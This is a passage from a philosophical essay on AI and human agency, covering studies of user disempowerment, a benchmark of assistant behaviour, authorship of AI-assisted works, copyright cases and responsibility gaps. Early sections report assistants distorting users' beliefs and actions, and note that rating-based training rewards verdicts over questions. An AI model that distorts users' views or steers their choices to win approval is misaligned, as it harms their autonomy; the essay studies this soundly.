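The most common kind of severe potential, in which Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude whether their partner was abusive and accepted its judgment. Others had it write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

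Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and found them for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. In the second group, people sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such remarks are almost exactly denials of having authored an act. These people's values hadn't changed, so they could tell that the messages didn't express them.

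The study found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. This is the result that bears most directly on aims, but it is weak evidence that such changes don't happen, because the method depends on people expressing regret or otherwise acknowledging harm in the same conversation. A person whose values had really changed, like Frankfurt's wholehearted victim of manipulation, would have nothing to regret by her new standards, so the study would miss her.

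None of these studies shows that AI has changed a person's ultimate aims. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to record people's values before they started relying on an AI system, follow them for years, compare them with similar people who didn't rely on one, and explain to them afterwards how the system had influenced them.

### What assistants do when users defer to them

Another approach is to test the assistants, as *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) did with 25 models on six behaviours. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another graded the models' replies.

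| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an odd priority, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money or another conventional benefit | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for help in finding an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
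| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

When asked to make a life decision, a typical assistant hesitated but then recommended something. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on value manipulation, at 25.1%. The newest models tested date from mid-2025, so the scores may not describe current models. Those mid-2025 models had already scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions.

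The benchmark measures assistants' replies, so it cannot show whether any user's aims changed. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that its standards are open to dispute. A friend who asks "Are you really turning down that salary because of a palindrome?" may be helping someone think, but an assistant that asked the same question could be marked down for steering the user. The 468 people who graded a sample of the replies agreed with one another rather poorly.

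### Questions, friction and good advice

Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, proposes an AI that questions people instead of steering them. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) starts from a dilemma. Life is becoming so complicated that people without AI help may be too overwhelmed to act effectively. But if AI arranges their choices for them, they may lose their autonomy. Governments already use *nudges*, which make the option planners think best the easiest to choose but leave the others available. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges its customers, but they all see the same counter and can talk about it. An AI system could nudge each person differently in every decision she makes.

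Koralus's solution is modelled on Socrates, who examined people's opinions by asking them questions. Career software of this kind might ask the claimant what she disliked about her last job and what would make her regret bookkeeping. If she still wanted to be a bookkeeper afterwards, she would have her own reasons. The proposal does well by the standards that separate teachers from manipulators, because she can see the method and may learn to ask such questions herself.

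Questions can steer people too. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates uses questions to lead an uneducated boy to a geometrical result that Socrates knew from the start. An AI that asks about job security first may lead more people to become bookkeepers than one that asks about enjoyment first. Koralus wants inquiry to be decentralised, which would help if people could compare questioners, but most people won't consult several, and they may not want to be questioned at all. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings has a reason to make it give verdicts instead of asking questions.

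The Cosmos Institute's *AI vs. the Self-Directed Career* puts more of the burden on individuals. It draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt, the German philosopher who thought people develop their abilities by directing their own activity. The essay warns of "autocomplete for life", in which a person accepts a suggested word, then a suggested task, and eventually a suggested purpose, without any single step seeming important. It recommends learning to tell one's own reasoned judgements from the pull of a suggestion, and keeping some *productive friction*. For example, a designer might still occasionally sketch by hand to keep her judgement in practice.

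The worry about small steps is plausible, though the essay offers little evidence for it. It notes that about 80% of free workers in early America were self-employed, compared with about 10% of Americans today, and suggests that people who lose the habit of directing their work may also lose the desire to. But those figures show who people worked for, not how far they shaped their lives. By Raz's standard, a farmer's son with no realistic choice except farming was less the author of his life than an employee who can choose among many careers. Friction is also harder on some people than on others. A claimant with two children and no income has less time for it than a designer with a salary.

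People may also reasonably prefer better advice to more independence. Raz's own account of authority supports this, since he held that someone has legitimate authority over a person if she does better at what she has reason to do by following him than by deciding for herself. If the career software has records of ten thousand people who retrained, it may predict better than the claimant whether she will still be in the job in five years. Ignoring its prediction merely to be independent would be foolish. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrendering to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

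The argument requires that she can tell when the advice is better, and the experiments suggest that people aren't very good at this without feedback. Raz also allowed that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. The choice of a career seems to be one of them, since a person has to live it and not just have it turn out well. But people can take advice and still decide for themselves. Many couples make an arranged marriage their own, although their parents suggested it, and the claimant can do the same with bookkeeping.

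Being able to change her mind would also help. The office could tell her how many people who followed the same recommendation later left the job, and could pay for a second course if the first proves to be a mistake. If it will pay only for the course the software picked, she has much less say in what happens next.

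## Authorship of texts, works and decisions

The claimant has years in which to make bookkeeping her own, even though the software suggested it. The officer who signs the widow's refusal letter has no such period of adjustment. When the letter arrives, its wording is final, her name is at the bottom, and a language model may have composed every sentence. Whether she is its author depends on what a person has to contribute to a work before it counts as hers. Four answers are common:

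- *Making:* she produced the words, images or sounds.
- *Control:* she determined the details.
- *Judgement:* she decided what belonged in the work and why, and her decisions shaped it.
- *Standing behind it:* she presents the work as hers and is prepared to defend or correct it.

### Five people who had help

A poet who writes alone meets all four criteria, so her case does not help in choosing between them. People who work through others or through machines usually meet only some.

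| Person | Making | Control | Judgement | Standing behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician with a ghostwritten speech | No | If she edits it closely | If she chose what to argue | Yes |
| Film director | Only in part | A great deal, through other people | Yes | Yes, along with the studio |
| Photographer | With the camera | Over framing, light and timing | Yes | Yes |
| Person who picks one of a hundred generated images | No | Little beyond the prompt | Mostly at the end | If she publishes it |
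| Judge who signs a clerk's draft | No | If she edits it closely | If she settled the outcome and the grounds | Yes |

Making a text is a poor criterion for being its author. George Washington wrote out the final text of his 1796 Farewell Address by hand, but Alexander Hamilton had composed much of the wording. Putting words on paper is not enough, since a monk who copied a Bible would then be its author. If authorship means composing the sentences, the address is largely Hamilton's, although Washington had given him an earlier draft and revised Hamilton's version.

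Control is a better test of authorship, because it explains how a director can be the author of a film in which she never appears. If she tells an actor to wait two seconds before answering, the scene changes. But no author controls everything, and a street photographer doesn't choose the expression on a passing stranger's face. Control over how a work is made also doesn't make someone the author of its composition, since a forger who copies a Vermeer controls every brushstroke of a composition that is still Vermeer's.

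Vermeer decided what should be in the picture, which suggests that judgement matters most. This is also why the judge's authorship depends on what she did before signing. If she studied the arguments, decided who should win and told her clerk on what grounds, the decision is hers even if the clerk wrote most of the prose. She has only given the draft her authority if she signed it without considering the case.

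Judgement isn't quite enough for authorship either. Ezra Pound's judgement shaped T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* when he cut large parts of it, but people still call Eliot its author because he wrote the lines and could refuse the cuts. An author also needs some authority over the result, and has to apply their judgement in enough detail to shape it.

A person who picks one of a hundred generated images has the final say but makes few of the detailed choices that shape the image. Photographers also take a hundred frames and print one, but they choose where to stand and when to press the shutter for each. *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophy thesis, proposes that AI-generated texts have a curator instead of an author, because the curator discovers a text she did not create. "Curator" also describes the person who picks the image. Curating takes taste, and a good curator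 deserves credit for what she finds.

Machines seem unable to stand behind a work, but standing behind a work is different from writing it. A novelist who disowns her first book still wrote it, and a newspaper can stand behind a report by somebody else. Neil Levy (2024), on the Oxford blog *Practical Ethics*, points out that many co-authors of scientific papers cannot answer for them. A lead author or a small group can usually defend the conclusions, while others on the list may not even understand the hypothesis well. Removing those people from the list would take authorship away from a great many working scientists, so anyone who denies that AI can be an author merely because it can't take responsibility needs a further argument.

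### Texts that nobody wrote

Sven Nyholm, who described the achievement gap with Danaher, is writing a short book on AI and authorship. He summarised its thesis in an interview, *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines* (Miller, 2026). He argues that a person's claim to be the author weakens as the person does less and AI does more, so someone can be fully the author of a text or only "kind of" its author. He also denies that the AI gains the authorship that the person loses. On this view some texts have no author, which he thinks may be fine.

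One of his reasons is what he calls the *elusive author problem*. He cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who observes that a chatbot may process consecutive questions in the same chat at different data centres. A user who wants to credit her co-author therefore has nothing more definite to credit than a scattered network of computers. This reason is weaker than it looks, because scattered groups can write things together, as scientists in twelve different cities do when they co-author a paper.

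A better reason is that the system lacks something that writing requires. René van Woudenberg and colleagues (2024) imagine a student, Alice, whose paper earns an A+ and the comment that the teacher learned something from it. Suppose ChatGPT wrote the paper. On the conservative view, the teacher's praise is then a mistake, however good the argument is, because such praise is for qualities that trace back to an author, and an author must have certain mental states and be able to take on commitments. The teacher can still call the argument valid, since validity is a property of the text, but she can't call anyone insightful for it. In *Big Tech is wrong*, Caterina Moruzzi likewise bases authorship on agency, responsibility and expression, and denies that today's systems have them.

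These arguments depend on claims about machine minds that many people dispute. Users don't seem to have a settled view. Nyholm notes that the same person may treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist, then have it produce an essay, which she hands in as her own work. She can't easily believe both that the chatbot is somebody she can confide in and that nobody else wrote the essay.

Nyholm's degree thesis raises a separate difficulty about how to measure "doing". An officer who retypes the AI's letter word for word has done more than one who reads it, notices that it ignores the funeral costs and has the system start again. But the officer who retypes it has a weaker claim to the letter. Nyholm could answer that noticing and deciding count as doing, and count for a lot, but he would then need to explain which kinds of doing matter.

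Texts don't always need an author. Claimants don't mind if nobody in particular wrote the paragraph giving the office's opening hours, but the paragraph explaining why a claim failed is different because it is presented as somebody's reasons. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established*, describes the equivalent problem in scholarship, where readers may accept an interpretation even though nobody can state its grounds, answer objections or withdraw it.

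### Reasons that change the work

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human*, argues that authorship depends on whether a person's judgement and reasons shaped the way the work developed, not on how many steps she performed, who had the first idea or who made the final selection. She can therefore hand over technical execution and remain the author, but she can't hand over creative judgement. Handing over execution may allow somebody who can't draw to express what she has observed.

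Cao adapts the idea of meaningful human control, a standard that requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. In creative work those reasons often don't exist at the start. A novelist may discover in chapter nine what her book is about. Cao therefore sets four conditions, which concern the whole course of the work:

1. The creator's reasons can form and change as she responds to what appears.
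2. She evaluates those changes, and does not merely drift with the system's suggestions.
3. The changes make a difference to what happens next.
4. She can reject the system's default direction and start one that it did not offer.

The third condition deals with people who invent reasons afterwards. Someone who gets a striking image can easily say she intended it all along, much as the participants in the Lund experiment explained a choice they had never made. Cao asks whether the reason altered any choice during the work. If a person says she cares about loneliness in her pictures, but would have kept the same picture without that concern, the concern didn't shape it.

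Intuitive artists can meet these conditions. A painter who can say only that something is wrong in the left corner still qualifies if she keeps noticing such things and acts on them. An articulate person may fail, because explaining a work well doesn't prove that they directed it. Cao therefore offers questions for self-examination, modelled on those investors ask company founders, rather than a test that others could apply. One question is whether another person who entered a similar prompt would get almost the same result.

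Cao also warns about personalised systems. If a system has learned that an illustrator likes blue, it will offer her more blue. She will accept some of it, which adds to the system's record that she likes blue. The system has predicted her preference without responding to any reason she has for using blue in this picture. The worry is plausible, but Cao's argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often this happens.

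The account gives a reasonable result for Sumner, who wrote almost none of the Rust version of Bun. His reasons shaped the port when he chose a mechanical translation over a redesign, decided how common patterns should carry over, and put a stop to long comments that excused workarounds. The port also preserves the structure of a program he had started himself. He has a good claim to be the author of the port as a whole, though a weak one to most of its million lines individually, some of which may have no author.

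Cao does not say that the four conditions are sufficient for authorship, and Pound's case shows why they are not. His reasons formed, changed and altered the poem. For shared work, Cao replies that if a person receives a share of the credit, somebody should be able to explain how that person's judgement shaped the relevant choices. Pound can have a share on those terms, but the conditions don't determine how large it is.

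### Creativity spread over people and machines

Some theorists think the search for the author rests on a mistaken idea of creativity. Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, argue that creativity has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour, which the idea of the solitary author obscures. On this view, generative AI exposes the solitary author as a Romantic myth rather than causing a crisis of authorship.

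*Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) builds on the psychologist Vlad Glăveanu's idea of *distributed creativity*, in which people, tools, institutions and conventions all help shape a work. It describes three ways a person and an AI system can create together. In *support*, the AI is a tool and the person keeps full control. In *synergy*, each responds to what the other contributes. In *symbiosis*, the two become so closely integrated that the boundary between their contributions gradually disappears. The modes differ in how independently the system can operate and how much agency people perceive in it. The paper also allows for rivalry, where AI competes with human creators or replaces them.

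This is hard to deny as a description of how works come about. Hamilton had read other people's speeches and wrote in a language he did not invent. But many things can contribute to a work without contributing in the same way. The supplier of the paper also made the Farewell Address possible, without writing any of it. A film has hundreds of contributors, and its closing credits list who did what. Symbiosis is the one mode that challenges this, because credit can't be assigned if nobody can separate the contributions. Even then, the second of Gaggioli and colleagues' two scales concerns *perceived* agency, and a system that feels like a partner may have contributed very little of the judgement or nearly all of it.

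### How people assign credit

Ordinary readers mostly seem to agree with Nyholm. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025) asked 602 people about a writer who had a high, medium or low level of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The more help the writer had, the less authorship, creatorship and responsibility participants assigned to her. Her ratings did not depend on whether the helper was a person or an AI.

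Participants did rate the helpers differently, giving human assistants more authorship, creatorship and responsibility than AI assistants that had provided the same level of support. So a writer loses as much credit by relying on ChatGPT as by relying on a friend, but ChatGPT gets less credit than the friend would have. Although ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, this is the pattern one would expect if people thought that part of the authorship had gone to nobody. Participants also considered it more important to disclose human help than AI help, which is surprising given how many universities and publishers now ask about AI.

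Attitudes toward computer authorship appear fairly stable. Henrickson and Leppänen ran an international survey on the subject in 2017 and 2018 and repeated it in 2024 and 2025. According to UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026), they found only minor change, although large language models had arrived between the two surveys.

The people who do the writing may feel the same loss. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had participants write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT users reported the weakest sense of owning their essays, and those with no tools reported the strongest. The ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting accurately from what they had written. The study had only 54 participants across three groups, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. A feeling of ownership also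 may not match what a person contributed. The diner whose glasses suggested a wine felt that she had chosen it, and a writer could just as easily feel like an impostor about an essay whose argument was her own.

Other people can misjudge who deserves credit too. Cao reports an earlier study in which describing an AI as an agent with standards of its own led the public to shift credit from the artist to the technology's developers. This happened even where the artist still made the final selection, and although the artist's contribution had not changed.

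Cao also discusses a *credit–blame asymmetry*, in which people readily blame a user for the harm an AI-written text does but hesitate to give her full credit for its merits. Cao regards this as a disadvantage to users that results from the lack of a clear standard. But the two reactions may rest on different criteria, since people can be blamed for a text they merely endorse or publish but usually get credit only if they shaped it. For example, an editor who prints a guest's libel is at fault for printing it, but nobody thinks she therefore deserves praise for the guest's good sentences.

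### Copyright as a test case

Copyright officials have to settle the question of authorship because they must either register a work or refuse it. In the United States, the first big AI case concerned a picture of railway tracks running into a tunnel of plants. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register it in 2018 and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and two federal courts upheld the refusal in 2023 and 2025. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

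The appeal court relied largely on the wording of the Copyright Act. Protection generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, an author's widow or children can inherit certain rights, and applicants must state the author's nationality. An AI system has no natural lifespan, family or nationality. These provisions are good evidence that Congress had human authors in mind, but they don't show that only human beings can write or paint.

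The courts never ruled on how much a human has to contribute, because Thaler had waived the argument that he was the author himself, as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the appeal was not an endorsement of the result. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), the Court remains free to take up the human authorship requirement in a later case.

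The Copyright Office had addressed the human contribution in a January 2025 report. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), states that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined "sufficient expressive elements". The report distinguishes using AI as an assistive tool from using it to replace human creativity, and concludes that with current, generally available technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control. Its example is a generated picture of a cat. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details the prompt did not specify, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, the clothes under its robe and an incongruous human hand.

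People can still get copyright protection for what they add to AI-generated material. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* describes a comic book whose registration covers the layout and story but not the generated pictures. In 2025 the maker of the image tool Invoke registered an AI-generated image after showing enough human authorship. The US Copyright Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI.

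### Six hundred and twenty-four prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter* tests whether someone who prompts an image generator can be the author of the resulting image. In 2022 Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He says he revised and entered prompts at least 624 times. He then altered the chosen image with Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Copyright Office offered to register his own alterations if he disclaimed the rest, but he refused and sued.

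Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait because he had posed the sitter, arranged the costume, draperies, light and shade, and evoked the expression. According to scholarship Allen also cites, Sarony left the staging and the camera to assistants. The Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) dismisses this as irrelevant because the Court didn't consider it. If it is true, though, the author in this founding case on photographic authorship had a role more like a film director's.

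The Office compares Allen with a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector supplies ideas, and the painter turns them into a picture. Neither effort nor the number of attempts changes that. The Office also cites Midjourney's instructions, which warned users that the system would randomise anything left out of the prompt and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

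Directors also leave a great deal to other people, so the Office needs to explain why Allen isn't one. The best answer, in a footnote to its brief, is that nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th. Each time, he could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again. An actor told to speak more slowly keeps everything else from the last take, but Midjourney gave Allen an entirely new image after each prompt.

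Allen's claim is somewhat better by Cao's criterion. Midjourney may not have retained the earlier attempts, but Allen remembered them, and his reactions to them presumably shaped his later prompts. How well he meets Cao's conditions depends on what he changed and why, but he never gave the Office his prompts. The Office asks who determined the expression in the finished picture, whereas Cao asks whose reasons steered the process that led to it.

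The Office's answer also depends on the technology. The same footnote excludes models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Someone who can say "keep everything, but turn her head towards the window", and get exactly that, has much of the director's control. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork* (Myers, 2026) reports that both sides have asked the court to decide *Allen* without a trial, and that the case was still pending in late November 2026.

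In China, by contrast, the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user as the author of an AI-generated image in November 2023. A man named Li had generated a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, and a blogger had used it without permission. The court agreed that an AI system cannot be an author, but it held that Li had expressed his own aesthetic choices by selecting prompts, setting parameters and adjusting them after seeing the results. Germany may end up somewhere in between. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* reports that a Munich court refused to protect generated images because they were too generic and nobody had reworked them, but left room for protecting works with substantial human input.

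### What legal authorship leaves open

The American and Chinese decisions can't both be right about what authorship is, but each may interpret its own country's law correctly. Legislators and judges design copyright to encourage new work while leaving ideas free for others to use, which is why American law gives so little weight to Allen's ideas. Outside copyright, having the idea can be the larger part of authorship, as it is for a scientist who proposes a hypothesis and leaves the experiments to her team.

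Legal authorship can also be a fiction in Hobbes's sense. American law treats an employer as the author of what its employees write in the course of their jobs, so a film studio can be the author of a script that no executive has read. Under a British law passed in 1988, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, similarly propose giving ownership to the person who orchestrated the work, as a practical default when nobody can separate the human and machine contributions. Such a rule would determine who may sell the work, even if the owner's judgement had barely influenced it.

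The law can deny authorship for equally practical reasons. The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges cannot be authors, for copyright purposes, when they write as part of their official duties, because everyone must be free to read and copy the law. The ruling doesn't imply that judges contribute nothing to their opinions, or that a judge who reasons her way to a decision is in the same position as one who signs whatever her clerk drafts.

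The details of the copyright cases are more useful than their verdicts. They show that a user's control can vary from one version of a tool to the next, that effort is a poor substitute for control, and that a single work can have a human author for some parts and no author for others. The officer's letter may well be such a work. If she added the paragraph about the funeral costs and the system composed the rest, she is the author of only that paragraph. The widow wants to know who decided that her insurance money counts as savings, not who may reprint the letter, and somebody who never saw the letter may have made that decision.

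## Answerability for what AI does

The officer whose name is on the refusal letter could tell the widow who composed it and which rule it cites. She may still want to know whether the people who run the office are callous, why money that paid for a funeral counts as savings, or when she will get her payment and an apology. The moral philosopher David Shoemaker thinks that demands like these involve different kinds of responsibility, and that someone can bear one kind without the others.

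### Three kinds of responsibility, or one

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes three conceptions:

- *Attributability:* an act or attitude expresses who someone is, so other people can call her cruel or generous because of it.
- *Answerability:* other people can assess the reasons she takes to justify what she did.
- *Accountability:* other people can sanction her for breaking the basic demands of a relationship, with anything from open resentment to a penalty.

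According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, the first kind evaluates a person's character, the second her judgement, and the third her regard for others.

To separate the first two, Shoemaker describes a mother who still loves her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her love reveals something about her, but he thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, because she doesn't love her son for reasons. To separate the last two, he tells two stories about a married couple. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary despite her repeated hints that she dislikes them, and she is privately disappointed. In the other, George has several affairs and Martha swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks she holds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second.

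In her reply, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She considers someone with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who doesn't leave the house for fear of contamination. The disorder explains much of what this person does, but people stop calling her a coward once they learn of it. Smith thinks this is because they no longer expect her to defend a judgement. Smith also suspects that the mother does have reasons for loving her son, such as the years they spent together. In the carnations case, Smith imagines that Martha finally loses patience and shouts at George. He has done exactly what he did before, so her shouting can't have changed the kind of responsibility he bears. On this view, George is answerable for both the carnations and the affairs, and people respond more harshly to the affairs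 because they are a worse failure.

Smith seems right about George, but her argument is harder to extend to organisations. A court can order the benefits office to repay the widow even if nobody there judged that insurance money is savings. Smith could call this legal responsibility, which she accepts may have its own conditions. Keeping all three words is therefore useful when discussing AI, because an organisation can meet one of the three demands but not another.

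Shoemaker and Smith agree that people are answerable only for what reflects their own evaluative judgements. Smith interprets this broadly to include many failures to notice things, since what people overlook often reflects what they think is important. An officer who approves the refusal of the widow's claim without opening the file is therefore answerable for leaving it closed. She might reply that her manager gives her a minute and a half for each claim, and the widow could then complain to the manager. But perhaps neither the officer nor the manager can say why funeral money counts as savings.

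### Can a harm be nobody's responsibility?

The computer scientist Andreas Matthias argued that some machines leave nobody to blame at all. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose what to do in the light of them.
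2. With ordinary machines, the maker's instructions pass this control to the operator. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine either, because it has information they lack or works too fast.
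5. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall. But the system learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable, and nobody could have predicted this one.

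Many of today's language models stop learning before their suppliers release them, so the third premise fits the lift better than the office's system. But Matthias also pointed out that programmers can't directly inspect what a neural network has learned and have to infer most of it from tests, which applies even after the network stops learning. The office may therefore not find out how its system treats life insurance until a widow complains.

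The first premise is the easiest to dispute, because a person can control whether to use a machine even if she can't predict what it will do. Someone who lets a vicious dog run loose is responsible if it bites someone, even though she didn't choose the victim. Matthias considers a similar point in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning people of the dangers, but he calls this a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. That is a fair reply in the case of one stranded executive, but it is less convincing if the office's system refuses sixty widows for the same reason and a trial on old files would have revealed the pattern before any of them applied.

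Other critics deny that there is a gap, or that it matters. Walton (2026) reviews several of them in *The Decision No One Authored*. Daniel Tigard argues that people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technological agents. Maximilian Kiener thinks that AI usually leaves too many responsible parties. Developers, managers and users may all have contributed to a harm, and it is hard to decide between them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. One of Matthias's own examples supports the second claim. He imagines a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay. Nobody is at fault and society bears the loss, as it does with many accidents.

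Kiener's description fits the benefits office well. The supplier built the system, the minister bought it, a manager set the pace of approvals and an officer pressed the key. If the widow only wants her money, any of them with a budget can pay her, and they can argue later about who owes what. But unlike the loss of a vehicle in a storm, the refusal of her claim came with a reason from the office. She can ask whose reason it was, and there may be no answer even if she has four people to blame.

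### Meaningful human control

Designers might try to build systems so that a gap never opens. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over weapons that select their own targets, where it expressed the principle that humans should ultimately remain in control. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical basis and set two conditions:

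- *Tracking:* the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing:* it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. As Walton explains this condition, that person must also have an appropriate moral understanding of what the system does.

In their theory of free will, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that a person has *guidance control* over an action if it comes from her own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven adapt this idea to machines. On their account, people can control a system without watching every step, as long as it would act differently if the relevant reasons were different.

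The benefits office could test whether its sign-off system tracks the legislators' reasons by running the widow's file twice, with and without her letter about the funeral. If the legislators meant to spare people who had spent the money on a burial, but the system refuses her both times, it isn't tracking their reasons. The office could then add an explicit exemption for funeral costs and see whether the refusals stop. Neither test involves the officer who approves the decisions. Human approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to track the legislators' reasons.

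Tracing is harder to establish. The officer is easy to find because her name is on the letter, but she doesn't know how the system treats insurance money, so the refusal doesn't trace back to her in the required sense. It might trace back to an official who tested the system before the office adopted it and understood what it would do to claimants like the widow. But there may be no such official. The condition requires one person who understands enough about both the software and benefits law, and that knowledge may be split between the supplier's engineers and the office's lawyers.

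Sign-off could therefore meet both conditions, but not through the officer's approval. Control of this kind also doesn't make a decision just. The tracking condition refers to the reasons of those who design and deploy a system, and the widow did neither. If the minister's aim is to save money by refusing widows, a system that refuses them responds to the minister's reasons, and the widow would have to argue that these aren't the *relevant moral* ones. Walton takes an example from Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven in which a commander knowingly deploys an autonomous weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The attack is unlawful, but they say that both conditions hold, and it is at least clear that the commander is to blame.

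### Decisions whose terms nobody judged

Walton argues that people can have meaningful control of a system without being answerable in the full sense for its decisions. The paper is a preprint that had not passed peer review when it appeared in June 2026, and its argument is conceptual. Walton discloses founding a company that builds AI systems for small businesses.

The main example is a firm that trains an AI system on its past hiring records to predict which applicants will be "high performers". A recruiter receives a ranked list and can override it. The system follows the firm's stated reasons, some people at the firm understand how it works, and everyone knows who approved each decision. Yet perhaps nobody asked what a high performer is, or whether that is the right thing to look for in this job. The supplier offered the label, its meaning came from the old records, and the recruiter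 took the ranking as evidence. Walton calls the result an *answerability gap*, in which many people can be connected to the decision but none of them judged its terms.

For Walton, a decision has an author only if someone exercises judgement at five points:

- the aim of the system
- the standard its outputs must meet
- how people check the outputs
- whether to act on a particular output
- the final form that somebody stands behind

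Someone not operating the system can settle the first two in advance, but the other three need fresh judgement each time. It isn't enough that the recruiter would defend the ranking if asked, because people can defend many things they have never thought about, and the reasons they give may not have influenced the decision.

A defender of meaningful human control could reply that the tracking condition already rules this system out, because if past prejudice shaped the firm's idea of merit, the system isn't responding to the relevant moral reasons. Walton answers with the example of a system that sorts customers' support requests by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition of escalation that nobody disputes. This system tracks good reasons, and its operators understand it, but the person using it may never have judged how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it.

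This shows that a standard can be correct without anyone having considered it. It doesn't show a serious problem, since customers who get help in a sensible order have little to complain about. The lack of human judgement matters more when people can reasonably disagree about the standard, such as whether insurance money counts as savings. The widow then needs someone to have considered the alternatives, because otherwise the office can only invent a defence after she complains.

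Governments rely on expert advice, so the argument would go too far if it implied that officials who depend on experts aren't answerable for their decisions. An official who sets the legal limit for lead in drinking water, for example, can't repeat the toxicologists' studies, so she accepts their figure. Walton handles such cases with the idea of *adoption*. A doctor's profession devised the clinical standards she follows, and she adopted them when she joined a practice that holds her to them. If an AI system drafts her notes, she compares each draft with what happened in the consulting room before she signs it. The recruiter's firm, by contrast, merely bought a tool with a built-in definition of merit.

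The official passes this test. She can explain why she accepts only a very small risk to children and can refer toxicology questions to people who can answer them, much as the sailor refers questions about the ship's course to his captain. If an AI system had suggested the figure, she would need a toxicologist who had examined it, or an established standard to compare it with.

But adoption is a loose requirement. No doctor has weighed every standard she works by, and most take on their profession's standards in bulk. If that counts as adoption, the firm could close its answerability gap at a single meeting by recording that the supplier's definition suits the job. Walton would presumably accept this if somebody at the meeting had really considered whether the definition was suitable, and admits that no design can force people to exercise judgement. Outsiders will often struggle to tell adoption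 from approval without thought, but they could ask which alternatives the firm rejected and what it changed. If a committee has approved forty definitions without changing any, it probably hasn't thought hard about them.

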